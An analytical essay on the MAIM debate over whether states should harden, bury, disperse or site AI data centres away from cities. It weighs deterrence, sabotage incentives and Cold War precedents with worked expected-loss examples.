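Defences can be useful even if they can't guarantee a site's protection. If an attacker needed ten hits to disable a site and the defences stopped half of all missiles, the attacker would have to fire about twenty. Defences therefore raise C as well as lowering s, because a larger salvo would look more like the start of a general war. Air defence seems worth having against a limited strike, but close to useless against a superpower that has decided to accept the consequences.

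### Burying a data centre

The usual way to protect something from missiles is to put it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this impractical for the largest AI sites. They write that construction could take three to five times as long as normal and total spending would rise to several hundred billion dollars. They give no source or calculation for these figures.

If a large data centre normally takes 18 months to build, three to five times as long means four and a half to seven and a half years. The delay would matter even if money did not. Even the shorter estimate adds three years, in which the computing capacity of the largest site would grow about 35-fold on Epoch AI's trend. That pace may well not last, and the owner could wait until the end to install the newest chips, but the power supply and cooling would still have to fit a cavern designed years before. Hendrycks and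 colleagues similarly argue that expanding an underground site tenfold would be prohibitively difficult.

The cost estimate of "several hundreds of billions" of dollars is harder to reproduce. Take a site that would cost $50 billion above ground, with $30 billion for chips and $20 billion for everything else. Burial doesn't make the chips more expensive, so even if it multiplied the other costs by five, the total would be $130 billion. To reach $300 billion, those other costs would have to rise more than 13-fold. For a site three times as large, the same fivefold increase gives a total of $390 billion. The estimate is therefore believable for a future project considerably bigger than today's sites, but seems too high for those that exist now.

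Heat is probably the hardest problem. Almost all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, so a site drawing 1,000 megawatts has to get rid of roughly 1,000 megawatts of heat. The computers can go under a mountain, but the heat and the power lines still have to come out somewhere. An attacker that couldn't reach the chips could bomb the cooling towers. Hendrycks and colleagues add that hackers and disloyal employees would remain a threat, and that saboteurs could interfere during the years of construction.

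A model's weights are easier to protect than the data centre that trained it. Two terabytes of weights fit on a handheld drive, and a government could keep copies in any existing bunker for almost nothing. A missile strike would then destroy the machines but not the trained model, although the owner would still need chips to run it.

Protecting a lab against spies can leave it more exposed to bombs. A lab worried about theft tries to avoid extra copies of its weights, because a thief needs only the least secure one. RAND therefore recommends keeping weights on a small number of closely watched systems. At SL5 it also recommends a policy under which lost encryption keys can't be recovered, and it ranks security well above keeping the system running. A lab that followed this advice to the letter could be left after an attack with a backup that nobody could open. The SL5 draft would also keep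 each enclave in one building and have large transfers carried on encrypted drives, which makes it harder to train one model across several sites.

### Spare power and cooling

An attacker can stop a data centre by cutting off its electricity or cooling, so the owner can prepare by having more than one source of each. This works very well against accidents. If two independent cooling systems are each out of action one day in a hundred, both will be out only one day in ten thousand.

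An attack is different because it can disable both cooling systems. Hackers who get into the first will probably get into the second if it runs the same software. It would make sense to follow the SL5 draft's approach to encryption devices and use pumps and controls from different suppliers, with as little in common as possible.

Backup diesel generators are hard to keep fuelled at a very large data centre. A site drawing 1,000 megawatts uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. A diesel generator produces about 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so the site would burn about 6 million litres a day, or around 200 tanker loads. Owners are unlikely to store enough fuel to run for weeks. A power plant on the site would avoid the need for diesel deliveries but give an attacker another target.

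Training can pause during a blackout, whereas a bank or hospital that depends on the same site needs service immediately. If the generators last long enough to save a copy of the weights and shut the chips down safely, the project loses little except time and can resume when the power returns. For an AI project, spare transformers and pumps stored some distance away may be a better purchase than more generators, because they shorten the time needed to replace damaged equipment.

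## Does protecting AI labs make an attack less likely or more likely?

An owner who stores spare transformers or puts a data centre under a mountain lowers s, the chance that an attack succeeds. If nothing else changed, this would make attacks less likely. But rivals can see much of the work and may wonder what it is for. Hendrycks and colleagues think fortifying AI projects would make war more likely, while several RAND researchers think leaving them exposed is more dangerous.

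### The case for leaving AI projects exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues take the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty as their precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union had both started building interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles, and each would have needed more missiles to get past the other's interceptors. The treaty limited each country to two interceptor sites, and the two countries cut the limit to one in 1974. Both governments chose to leave nearly all their citizens exposed, because mutual vulnerability restrained both sides.

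On this view, AI projects should stay exposed for the same reason. A government that can't count on finishing a dangerous project has little reason to start one. A country that buries its data centres and shuts out saboteurs frees itself from this restraint. Its rivals will probably take this as a bid for monopoly, since a company that only wanted to sell AI services would have little reason to spend billions on surviving a superpower's missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects.

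Hendrycks and Khoja accept some security, but advise against hardening that rivals could see as "a drastic escalation". They expect a secretive, heavily fortified race to end in panic. If labs remain vulnerable, a worried government can also put off an attack while it gathers evidence, because it will still be able to attack later.

### The case for making them able to survive

In the early 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at RAND studied the overseas bases of American bombers and concluded that a surprise attack could destroy most of the aircraft on the ground. Because the bombers were both a serious threat to the Soviet Union and vulnerable to attack, both countries would have had a reason to strike first in a crisis. Hardened silos and missile submarines later reduced this danger because much of each arsenal would survive an attack.

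Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic. He says the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes the threat of a first strike permanent. He grants that both sides explored first-strike weapons and plans for fighting a nuclear war, but says senior leaders always knew that large nuclear strikes were futile.

His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

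- reassurance, including the promise not to attack
- good intelligence about rivals' AI
- enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind
- resilience, which he considers the most important

The United States would hide, disperse, defend and harden its AI sites, and keep duplicates of important parts. It would also prepare the rest of society, for instance by training people to keep power and water systems running when some equipment fails. Mazarr expects few of the deliberate misuses of AI to come from another great power. Much of this work would therefore be useful even if China never considered an attack.

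*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Its aim is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options as possible for afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. To do this, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' military uses of AI.

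These countermeasures would make the United States harder to attack and also less tempted to attack, because they would reduce L, the loss it would suffer if China got ahead. Suppose s is 0.6, q is 0.5 and C is 20. If L is 100, an American attack on a Chinese project would prevent an expected loss of 30, which is more than C, so attacking would be worthwhile. If countermeasures cut L to 50, the attack would prevent an expected loss of only 15, which is less than C. This depends on the countermeasures working. Mazarr notes that the MAIM paper describes AI as generally favouring attackers, and if that is right, L will stay high.

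Protection could also help two rivals avoid sabotage that leaves both worse off. In Root's one-round game, the United States and China sabotage each other, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. As an invented example, suppose an attacker gains 10 from sabotage but uses up 4 to carry it out, and the victim loses 20. Each side nets 6 by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up at −14. If protection makes sabotage a quarter as effective, an attacker would gain only 2.5 and still use up 4, so neither side attacks. Both are then better off by 14, minus what they spent on protection.

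This works only if attacking costs something. In his contribution to Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would be so cheap that even a tiny chance of success would justify them. With q at 0.5 and L at 100, a cyberattack with a 2 per cent chance of success prevents an expected loss of 1, so it is worthwhile if C is 0.5. A well-protected lab should therefore expect constant attempts, most of which will fail. Mueller also warns that partial protection may achieve little, because attackers can target any remaining weak point.

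### A submarine or a missile shield?

The two camps mostly agree about nuclear history but disagree about whether an AI project is more like a nuclear-armed submarine or a missile shield. A submarine that survives an attack can punish the attacker, but it can't stop the attacker's own submarines from firing, so each country can tolerate the other's submarines. A working missile shield takes away the rival's ability to punish, which frees its owner to act.

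The 1972 treaty reflected this difference. It limited missile shields but let both countries hide their submarines and strengthen their silos. One of the two interceptor sites it allowed could defend a field of missile silos. So the treaty partly supports both camps, as a precedent for leaving some things exposed and protecting others.

MAIM leaves AI projects exposed to attack for a good reason. A submarine on patrol is about as threatening next year as it is now. A protected AI project that was recursively improving itself would become more capable every month, even if nobody attacked anyone, and might eventually produce something that defeated a rival's nuclear deterrent. Protecting it could therefore let its owner upset the balance that protected submarines preserve.

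The comparison with a submarine is also loose because the data centre would not be what retaliates. If China destroyed an American data centre, the United States could respond with submarines, bombers and hackers that the attack had not touched. Mazarr himself wants to preserve the ability to retaliate with many different tools. Protecting the data centre would deter China mainly by making an attack likely to fail, which is deterrence by denial, rather than by guaranteeing a second strike as a submarine does.

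But the ABM Treaty precedent for MAIM has a gap too. Exposed cities were fairly safe because the weapons that would be used to retaliate were not exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM shouldn't be held to this standard because it relies on preemption rather than retaliation. This is a reasonable answer to critics who demand a second strike, but it makes the treaty harder to use as a precedent, because the restraint the treaty preserved came from the fear of retaliation.

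A defender of MAIM could answer that countries would be able to hit back. A government whose AI project had been wrecked would still have its hackers and missiles, and could wreck the attacker's project in return. The threat of retaliation should restrain two countries that are about level. It would do little to restrain a country that was losing the race, which might gladly lose its own project to destroy a more advanced one, a trade Mueller compares to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen.

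The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AGI would not provide a reliable way to disarm a nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. Both tasks are enormously complex, and nobody could test either one under real conditions. The nuclear power could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements, disconnected networks and other ways of delivering warheads. If Fearon is right, a country with a protected AI project still could not safely invade or subjugate a nuclear rival, so the rival has little need to keep that project vulnerable to attack.

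If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether, the shield is the better comparison. Resilient Equilibrium therefore suits a world in which AI improves gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. It would be much riskier if a recursion could put one country far ahead within a year.

### The danger during construction

Even if a protected project is safer than an exposed one, rivals may attack before the protection is finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 20. Before the hardening is finished, s is 0.6, so an attack would prevent an expected loss of 30. That is more than C, so a rival gains by attacking. Afterwards, s is 0.1 and an attack would prevent an expected loss of only 5, which is less than C, so a rival no longer gains by attacking.

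With these numbers, an attack would also have been worthwhile before the work began. The rival might have held off because it had time to wait. Suppose it puts q at 0.5 only because it thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and it expects to find out which within a year, before the project can be completed. The table shows its gain after subtracting C.

| The rival's choice | If the site stays exposed | If hardening will be finished within the year |
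|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, then learn that q is 0.9 | 34, by attacking | 0, since an attack no longer pays |
| Wait, then learn that q is 0.1 | 0, no attack | 0, no attack |
| Average gain from waiting | 17 | 0 |

If the site will stay exposed, the rival does best to wait, and half the time it will learn that it has no reason to attack. But the rival does best to attack now, before it knows whether the project is dangerous, if the site will soon be out of reach. This is probably the best argument for the MAIM position, and it doesn't depend on any comparison with nuclear weapons.

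The argument applies to protection that is slow and visible. If the owner could finish before the rival could react, there would be no attack. Even slow work may be dangerous for only part of the time it takes. With q at 0.5, an attack stops paying once s drops below 0.4. If s fell steadily from 0.6 to 0.1 over five years, the site would be worth attacking for the first two years. An owner could shorten this period by starting with the measures that take effect fastest, such as storing spare parts and backup copies, and leaving the tunnels for later.

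Starting while q is low would help even more. At q = 0.1, attacking a completely exposed site would prevent an expected loss of only 6. Few governments would risk a war to stop someone putting air defences around a data centre that seemed unlikely to produce a superintelligence. The leading labs may be running out of time to start this early, since Anthropic thinks AI could be automating the work of top research teams by early 2027.

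Owners also have a reason to delay protection. Mueller notes that they pay most of its cost in advance, and that the more they value reaching AGI first, the more they will mind anything that slows them down. Companies may therefore put off serious protection until the danger is obvious, which is when rivals will find the construction most alarming.

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, built inside a mountain, is an example of a target moving out of reach. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran's nuclear programme would soon enter a "zone of immunity" from Israeli attack. Israel did not attack that year. In June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and American aircraft then hit Fordow with heavy bombs that Israel did not have.

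Burial clearly created pressure to attack early, but that pressure was not enough by itself to cause an attack. This may be partly because American bombs could still reach the plant, so Israel was not facing its last chance to stop it. Similarly, one rival might be unable to destroy a data centre that another still could, and the weaker rival would face the pressure to attack earlier.

### Some kinds of hardening are more alarming than others

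Much of the disagreement arises because people use one word for measures with very different effects. The table gives rough judgements of how a rival superpower would see each measure.

| Kind of protection | Effect on an attack | Effect on what rivals can see | How alarming it would probably be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security against criminals and terrorists | Little, for a superpower | Little | Hardly at all |
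| Security against the best intelligence agencies | Covert sabotage becomes much harder | Research becomes much harder to follow | Very, near a recursion |
| Checks for tampering | Covert sabotage is more likely to fail | Little | Somewhat |
| Spare parts and backups | Damage lasts for less time | None | Slightly |
| Better tracing of attacks | C rises, because the attacker can't hide | None | Hardly at all |
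| Air defences | Small strikes are more likely to fail | None | Somewhat |
| Buried or secret sites | Missile strikes become much harder | Rivals may lose track of projects | Very |

Mueller recommends looking for measures that serve one purpose without undermining another. He thinks most ways of protecting AI from attack give their owner little offensive power, and many resilience measures pose little or no threat to others. He regards better tracing of covert attacks as desirable without qualification. Stockpiling spare parts such as transformers is unlikely to start a war, though a strict supporter of MAIM might still object that it reduces the delay sabotage can cause.

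### Security against thieves also keeps out spies

Both camps want to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous models. But MAIM relies on espionage, at least until inspections begin, and a lab can't easily keep out a terrorist group's hackers while letting in China's. Barnett and Scher's narrow range of acceptable security depends on states being much better hackers than anyone else. If AI has closed much of that gap, as Anthropic reports, stopping criminals may require defences that would recently have kept out an intelligence agency.

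Labs' security may stop being moderate without any government deciding that it should. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a well-funded project could use so many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software that even top-priority state operations would struggle to breach it. Better AI surveillance could also make covert sabotage harder. Nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, so a policy of moderate security has to keep adjusting to the balance between them.

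Keeping spies out can make an attack more likely if the rival is already worried enough to attack, and less likely if it isn't. The rival that thinks q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, with s at 0.6, L at 100 and C at 20, attacks if it can learn nothing more. If its spies can find out the truth, it attacks only if they find that q is 0.9, which happens half the time. A less worried rival might see only a one in four chance that q is 0.9, which makes its overall estimate 0.3. An attack would then prevent an expected loss of 18, less than C, so without spies it would never attack. With spies, it would attack in the one case out of four where they found that q is 0.9.

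Being able to steal the technology can also make a rival less desperate. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use. China would then want to spy on American labs but have little reason to attack them. Suppose this makes L only 40 for China. With s at 0.6 and q at 0.5, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 12, which is less than a C of 20. If the United States made theft impossible and L rose to 100, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 30, which is more than C. Protecting labs very well against theft but not against missiles could therefore make a missile strike more likely, and that danger would remain after the work was finished.

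That doesn't mean labs should let China steal their models. Criminals might then steal them from China, and rivals can follow a leading lab without theft. *Against racing to AGI* mentions accusations that some companies have used ordinary paid access to copy much of a competitor's ability by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. So a lab could guard its weights closely and still let rivals follow at a distance by selling access to its models. That would stop working if the lab kept its best models for its own research.

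Hiding data centres creates a similar problem for Mazarr, whose strategy also depends on good intelligence. If China followed his advice and hid its own sites, American analysts would know less. *Against racing to AGI* describes a scenario in which a government notices that its rival has begun to hide its most advanced work, wrongly concludes that the work is in a particular data centre, and considers firing missiles at it. Dispersed sites in known places would give some of the same protection with less risk of such a mistake.

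Inspections could largely replace espionage. A lab could then keep out spies and thieves while its rival got more reliable information than it had been able to steal. If the lab adopts the strictest security before inspections begin, its rival can see very little in the meantime. Governments could avoid this gap by agreeing to start both at the same time.

### When only one side is protected

RAND's approach works best if both countries can survive an attack, while MAIM works best if neither can. But one country will probably become better protected than the other, at least for a while.

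The protected country might then become more willing to attack. Suppose American leaders are considering an attack on a Chinese project, with s at 0.6, q at 0.5 and L at 100. The attack would prevent an expected loss of 30. If China could wreck American AI projects in return, C might be 40, and the United States would hold back. If American projects were well protected and China's were not, C might fall to 25, and an attack would be worthwhile. Protection would then act like a missile shield, even if the protected data centres contained nothing extraordinary. The effect would be smaller if American leaders mainly feared a wider war, which hardened data centres would do little to prevent.

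It's unclear whether the United States or China would get ahead in protecting its AI labs. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American AI sector already make it difficult to attack. But private companies own most of it, and they can resist expensive precautions they don't believe in. He describes China's AI sector as more centrally controlled, so its government may find it easier to order companies to protect themselves.

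Even if the United States and China protected their projects at the same pace, other countries could be left behind. *Against racing to AGI* notes that deterrence could become unstable if only some states lost the ability to sabotage AI projects, or could still attack but not do enough damage. Cyberattacks may already be too weak, since few have had a major effect even in wars involving leading cyber powers. Russia might then see missiles as its only option.

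This is the case behind Hendrycks and Khoja's warning about a preventive war by Russia. Russia can't respond by hardening, because it has no comparable project to protect. But its C would be enormous, since attacking the United States would risk a nuclear war. Russian leaders would probably take that risk only if they thought their nuclear deterrent was about to fail. The most useful reassurance may therefore concern Russia's nuclear forces, such as a promise not to use AI to hunt for its submarines. Russia would have trouble checking that the promise was kept, however.

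Rewards might also discourage an attack. Mueller thinks reassurance and rewards may be more promising for the United States with other countries than with China, at least in the near term. Continued access to advanced AI services, for example, would give a weaker state something to lose by attacking the data centres that supplied them.

### What an agreement not to fortify could cover

The ABM Treaty was practical partly because it limited large objects that satellites could photograph, mainly launchers and radars. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide these objects from them. An AI agreement could apply the same rules to underground halls, reinforced buildings and air defences.

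The agreement could not do the same for computer security. Satellites can't show how secure a lab's software is, and no government would agree to make its companies leave known flaws unrepaired. An agreement not to fortify would therefore mostly keep data centres exposed to missiles, although Hendrycks and colleagues would much prefer rivals to use cyberattacks. If labs became very secure against hackers while their buildings stayed exposed, the agreement would preserve only the most dangerous form of sabotage.

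Mueller doubts that anyone could easily make the American AI sector vulnerable on purpose, because it is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several companies. He also points out that nuclear vulnerability came much more from physics than from any American wish to be held hostage. Missile defence was difficult, and a few warheads could do enormous damage. A rival may not find an exposed data centre very reassuring, because it is a much smaller hostage than an exposed city.

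Countries' AI sectors could also be attacked in wars that had nothing to do with superintelligence. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which either side might attack the other's AI sector to weaken its economy or armed forces. Iran's drone strikes in the Gulf have given data-centre owners another reason to want air defences. To be accepted, an agreement would have to allow defences against a few drones.

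The ABM Treaty addressed a similar problem by capping interceptors at 100 per site, enough to help against a small or accidental launch but far too few to stop an arsenal of more than a thousand missiles. Governments could set a similar limit on the defences at each data centre. They would have to revise it as weapons changed, and one of them might eventually withdraw. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed defences against smaller hostile states. Russia responded by developing weapons designed to get past the new defences, rather than attacking before they were ready. This suggests that a rival facing new AI defences may be more likely to improve its means of sabotage than to start a war.

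A limit on how much computing power a country may fortify might suit both camps better than a ban. Suppose each country could put 5,000 AI chips in a bunker, with copies of its finished models. After an attack, the government could still run those models for its most important work. But a training run that took 100,000 chips 100 days would take those 5,000 chips at least 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Like a submarine, the reserve would preserve what its owner already had, without letting it pull far ahead. Nevo's proposed pilot sites, which would run finished models but not train new ones, could be a start.

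The limit would have to fall as chips and algorithms improved. It might also have to be quite low from the beginning, because a recursion would use already trained models as its AI researchers. A bunker with enough chips to run many of these models could become a protected place to start a recursion.

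## Does building data centres far from cities make an attack less deadly or more tempting?

Most AI chips will probably stay in large buildings above ground, whatever limits governments set on bunkers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose city avoidance, which would put the largest of these buildings in remote places. It is the least discussed of the four measures, and Hendrycks and Khoja omit it from their list of MAIM's recommendations.

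Hackers can corrupt a training run in a remote data centre as easily as one in a city. Building far from cities matters mainly if attacks escalate to drones, missiles or bombs.

### What the nuclear powers did

Hendrycks and colleagues take the idea of remote data centres from the Cold War. They write that the superpowers deliberately put missile silos and command facilities far from major population centres. This is roughly right about American silos. In the 1960s the United States buried 1,000 Minuteman missiles under ranches and farmland, mostly in Montana, the Dakotas, Wyoming and Missouri. But sparing civilians was only one reason for choosing these places. The air force already had bases there, the land was cheap, northern sites shortened the route over the Arctic, and missiles from Soviet submarines would have taken longer to get there than to the coasts.

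The air force was less careful with its biggest missile, the Titan II. It put 54 Titan IIs around Tucson, Wichita and Little Rock, where it also had bases. The Tucson physicist James McDonald warned that fallout from an attack on the nearby silos could reach the city.

The claim that command facilities were built far from cities is mostly wrong. The headquarters of America's nuclear bombers and missiles stood on the edge of Omaha, the country's main air-defence bunker is inside a mountain beside Colorado Springs, and the Pentagon is across the river from Washington. One of America's two main bases for missile submarines is about 30 kilometres from Seattle. Soviet leaders had their bunkers in and around Moscow.

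The "no cities" doctrine of 1962 concerned where missiles would land, not where governments kept them, though people sometimes confuse it with city avoidance. In a speech at the University of Michigan that June, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim to destroy the enemy's forces, not its population. The Soviet Union would then have a strong reason to spare American cities.

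The doctrine did not last long as public policy. Soviet officials rejected it, partly because many military targets were in or near cities. It also looked like preparation for a first strike, since attacking missiles works best before the enemy has fired them. By the middle of the decade McNamara was emphasising "assured destruction", which he measured by how much of the Soviet population and industry American weapons could destroy. American war plans kept some options for withholding attacks on cities, but nobody knows whether leaders would have used them.

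Putting missile silos in remote areas might not have saved many people. Official American estimates in the 1970s of the deaths from a Soviet attack on the silos ranged from under 1 million to about 20 million. Most of the deaths would have come from fallout, which wind would have carried for hundreds of kilometres.

Building away from cities makes more sense for data centres than it did for missile silos, because an attacker could disable a data centre with conventional explosives. A conventional missile is deadly for perhaps a few hundred metres, so a gap of several kilometres would protect nearly everyone who didn't work at the site, as long as the missile hit its target.

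International law already contains a weak form of this idea. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires governments, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. China has joined it, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. The rule would cover a data centre only if it counted as a military objective, which is unclear when the company running it sells chatbots to the public and computing to the armed forces.

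### Fewer deaths and less pressure to retaliate

A strike on a remote data centre could still kill civilians. The engineers and guards at a commercial site are civilians, and a site that is still growing may have thousands of construction workers on it. Jason Ross Arnold's critique of MAIM in AI Frontiers is too optimistic in describing the proposed sites as places that a rival could hit "without civilian casualties".

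An attacker could reduce these deaths by announcing the strike an hour ahead, which would give the staff time to leave but not to move the hardware. They might save a copy of the model's weights first, so a warning would suit an attacker that wanted to destroy computing power better than one that wanted to destroy a particular model. A warning would be much less useful beside a large city, because nobody could evacuate the city in an hour.

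Leaders may also find it easier not to retaliate when an attack destroys machines but kills few people. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million. Donald Trump prepared a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that about 150 Iranian deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

In the same incident, the lack of a crew seems to have restrained the American response, but it may also be why Iran was willing to shoot at all. An Iranian commander said his forces had deliberately spared an American plane flying nearby with about 35 people on board.

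### When a cheaper attack is easier to order

Moving a data centre away from a city lowers C in the strike condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is 0.4, q is 0.5 and L is 100, so an attack would prevent an expected loss of 20. If the data centre is in a suburb and C is 30, a rival would lose 10 by attacking. If it is in a desert and C is only 15, the rival would gain 5, so it would attack.

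Moving the site away from cities changes the rival's decision only when sqL is between 15 and 30. Below 15, the rival does not attack either way. Above 30, it attacks wherever the site is, so the only effect of the move is to save lives. A remote site is therefore most clearly useful against a government already desperate enough to attack a site near a city, and riskiest with one that is worried but undecided.

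This objection is inferred from how deterrence works. MAIM's best-known critics have focused on red lines, poor intelligence and retaliation, and have said little about where data centres should be. But strategists had much the same argument about nuclear weapons. In 1974 James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, announced that the United States would prepare smaller nuclear strikes on selected targets. Supporters said nobody believed a threat to destroy whole cities in response to a limited attack. Critics replied that leaders would find it easier to start a nuclear war if it looked manageable.

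A supporter of MAIM could give Schlesinger's answer. If bombing a data centre would kill thousands of people in a suburb, its owner may not believe that a rival would do it, and then the threat will not restrain the project. A low C makes the threat believable, which might deter anyone from starting the project. This works if the builder is willing to stop. If the builder would press on because it expects sabotage to cause only a delay, a low C leads to more attacks.

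The invented figures below show why the net effect is hard to predict. In this example, moving a data centre away from cities makes an attack four times as likely, but each attack is much less deadly and a third as likely to lead to war.

| | Site near a city | Remote site |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 5% | 20% |
| Deaths at or near the site if someone attacks | 2,000 | 50 |
| Expected deaths at or near the site | 100 | 10 |
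| Chance that an attack leads to war | 30% | 10% |
| Overall chance of war | 1.5% | 2% |

The people living near the data centre are far safer, but everyone else is in slightly more danger. The overall risk of war would fall only if the chance of an attack escalating dropped below 7.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures. Since a war between nuclear powers could kill millions, the case for building far from cities depends more on how well it prevents escalation than on how many nearby residents it protects.

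An owner could instead build near a city on purpose, so that the residents serve as a shield. This would raise C without hurting the project. No democratic government could admit to such a policy, and the Geneva rule is meant to prevent it. But a company that chooses a city for its power supply gets some of the same protection without intending to.

### One remote site or several scattered ones

Data centres can be remote without being dispersed. A single attack could destroy everything at one large desert site. Ten smaller sites in ten cities would be dispersed, but attacks on them could kill many people. Dispersal matters mainly as protection against a decapitation strike, a sudden attack meant to remove a rival's leadership or, in this case, most of its advanced AI capacity at once.

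If an attack destroys each site with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a country keeps 10 per cent of its capacity on average, whether it puts everything at one site or divides it equally among ten. But dividing it lowers the chance of losing everything from 90 per cent to about 35 per cent (0.9^10). The attacker must also hit ten places instead of one, which would look much more like the start of a general war.

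Dispersal helps most if a little surviving capacity is enough, for example to run finished models that defend the country's networks. Continuing a large training run is harder. If the run needs at least five of the ten sites, the attack stops it 99.8 per cent of the time, which is worse for the owner than having one site. Dispersal protects such a run only if attacking more sites weakens the attack on each one. If each site had an even chance of surviving, the attack would stop the run only about 38 per cent of the time.

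Attacks on different sites may also succeed or fail together. flyingpenguin's blog post *Datacenters Are America's National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones* points out that cloud companies put their backup sites only tens of kilometres apart to keep copies of data synchronised. These backups protect against fires and broken equipment, but an enemy can hit all the sites at the same time.

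A shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of dispersal, even if the sites are on different continents. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that one flaw lets the attacker disable all ten sites, and that otherwise each site has an even chance of surviving. Any given site then has a 90 per cent chance of being disabled, and the chance of losing all ten is about 80 per cent. If the sites failed independently at the same 90 per cent rate, the chance of losing all ten would be about 35 per cent. Dispersed sites therefore need different suppliers and control software as well as different locations.

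Mazarr includes dispersal in his plan to prevent a successful first strike on the American AI sector. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM*, a forum post by someone who builds nuclear reactors, proposes spreading key infrastructure much more widely, across regions and eventually planets.

Dispersal could also reduce the pressure on the owner to rush. A government with all its best chips in one place might fear losing them at any moment, and so start a recursion before the safety work was ready. With ten sites, waiting could be less risky.

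However, spreading chips across many sites can undo the benefit of building far from cities. If an attacker destroyed a remote flagship site, the government could give the country's remaining chips to the leading lab. Many of those chips are in ordinary data centres close to their customers, such as the large cluster in the suburbs of Washington, and these data centres might become the next targets.

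### How far apart the pieces of a training run can be

Dispersal does little to protect training if the chips have to be together, so its value depends largely on how well distant sites can train a model jointly. During training, groups of chips process different data and then combine their results into one update to the model's weights. Distance itself is a small problem, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre.

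The amount of data is a bigger problem. For a model with a trillion weights, an update might take up 2 terabytes, which would take 16 seconds to send at 1 terabit per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips spend more than 60 per cent of their time waiting. Exchanging updates only once every 100 steps cuts this to less than 2 per cent, though the model may learn somewhat less from each step.

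Companies have used both faster connections and less frequent exchanges to train models across distant sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 kilometres apart, to train models together. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which separate groups of chips train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a model on machines in several countries, but that model had 10 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have.

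So a company can divide frontier training among a few large sites with excellent connections. Dividing it among dozens of small sites was still unproven at that scale when these companies announced their results. A single large site remains attractive because, as Epoch AI notes, more capacity in one place makes it easier to train more capable models.

Some kinds of AI work are easier to spread across distant sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, and separate machines can run those attempts. A recursion might be similar, because thousands of AI researchers could work on different experiments in different places and exchange little more than code and results. Bombing one site might not stop them.

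### Where the largest data centres are

The table gives Epoch AI's power estimates for the three largest known sites in the world and two of the largest known in China. The populations are rounded from the 2020 censuses.

| Site | Power for computing | People nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1,900 in New Carlisle; 100,000 in South Bend, about 20 km away |
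| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 630,000 in Memphis, where the site is |
| OpenAI Stargate, Texas | 824 MW | 125,000 in Abilene, on the edge of the city |
| VNET campus, Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 221 MW | 1.7 million in an administrative area larger than Denmark |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 3.4 million in greater Hohhot, including the countryside |

Epoch AI reports that about 80 per cent of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. It also estimates that its database covers only 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so China may have larger sites that are not listed.

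None of the three American sites is really remote. New Carlisle is far enough from South Bend for a conventional strike to spare the city, but Colossus 2 is inside Memphis. Some of the next generation will also be near cities. Microsoft's Fairwater site, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, is between Milwaukee and Chicago, and OpenAI's planned site in New Mexico (1,750 megawatts) is close to El Paso. Meta's Hyperion (1,632 megawatts), however, is in a thinly populated part of Louisiana.

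The most remote proposal, the Stratos Project, is also by far the largest. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimum Viable Project Architecture* describes a plan for some 60 buildings on 40,000 acres of a rural valley in Utah. At full size it would draw about 9 gigawatts, twice what the whole state uses now. The site would be far from cities, but it would concentrate a very large amount of computing in one place.

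American companies choose locations mainly for electricity, land and permits. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that getting a grid connection can take years in some parts of the country. Residents increasingly object to data centres because they use a lot of power, water and land and create few jobs, and some counties have stopped approving new ones. A company may therefore build further from cities because fewer people live there to object.

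Models that answer customers in real time benefit from being near them because this reduces network delay, while training can happen almost anywhere. Governments could therefore ask companies to put training far from cities without making chatbots slower. But the same chips can often do both jobs, so a site near a city could still be used for training, and a site used only to answer questions could still look threatening from outside.

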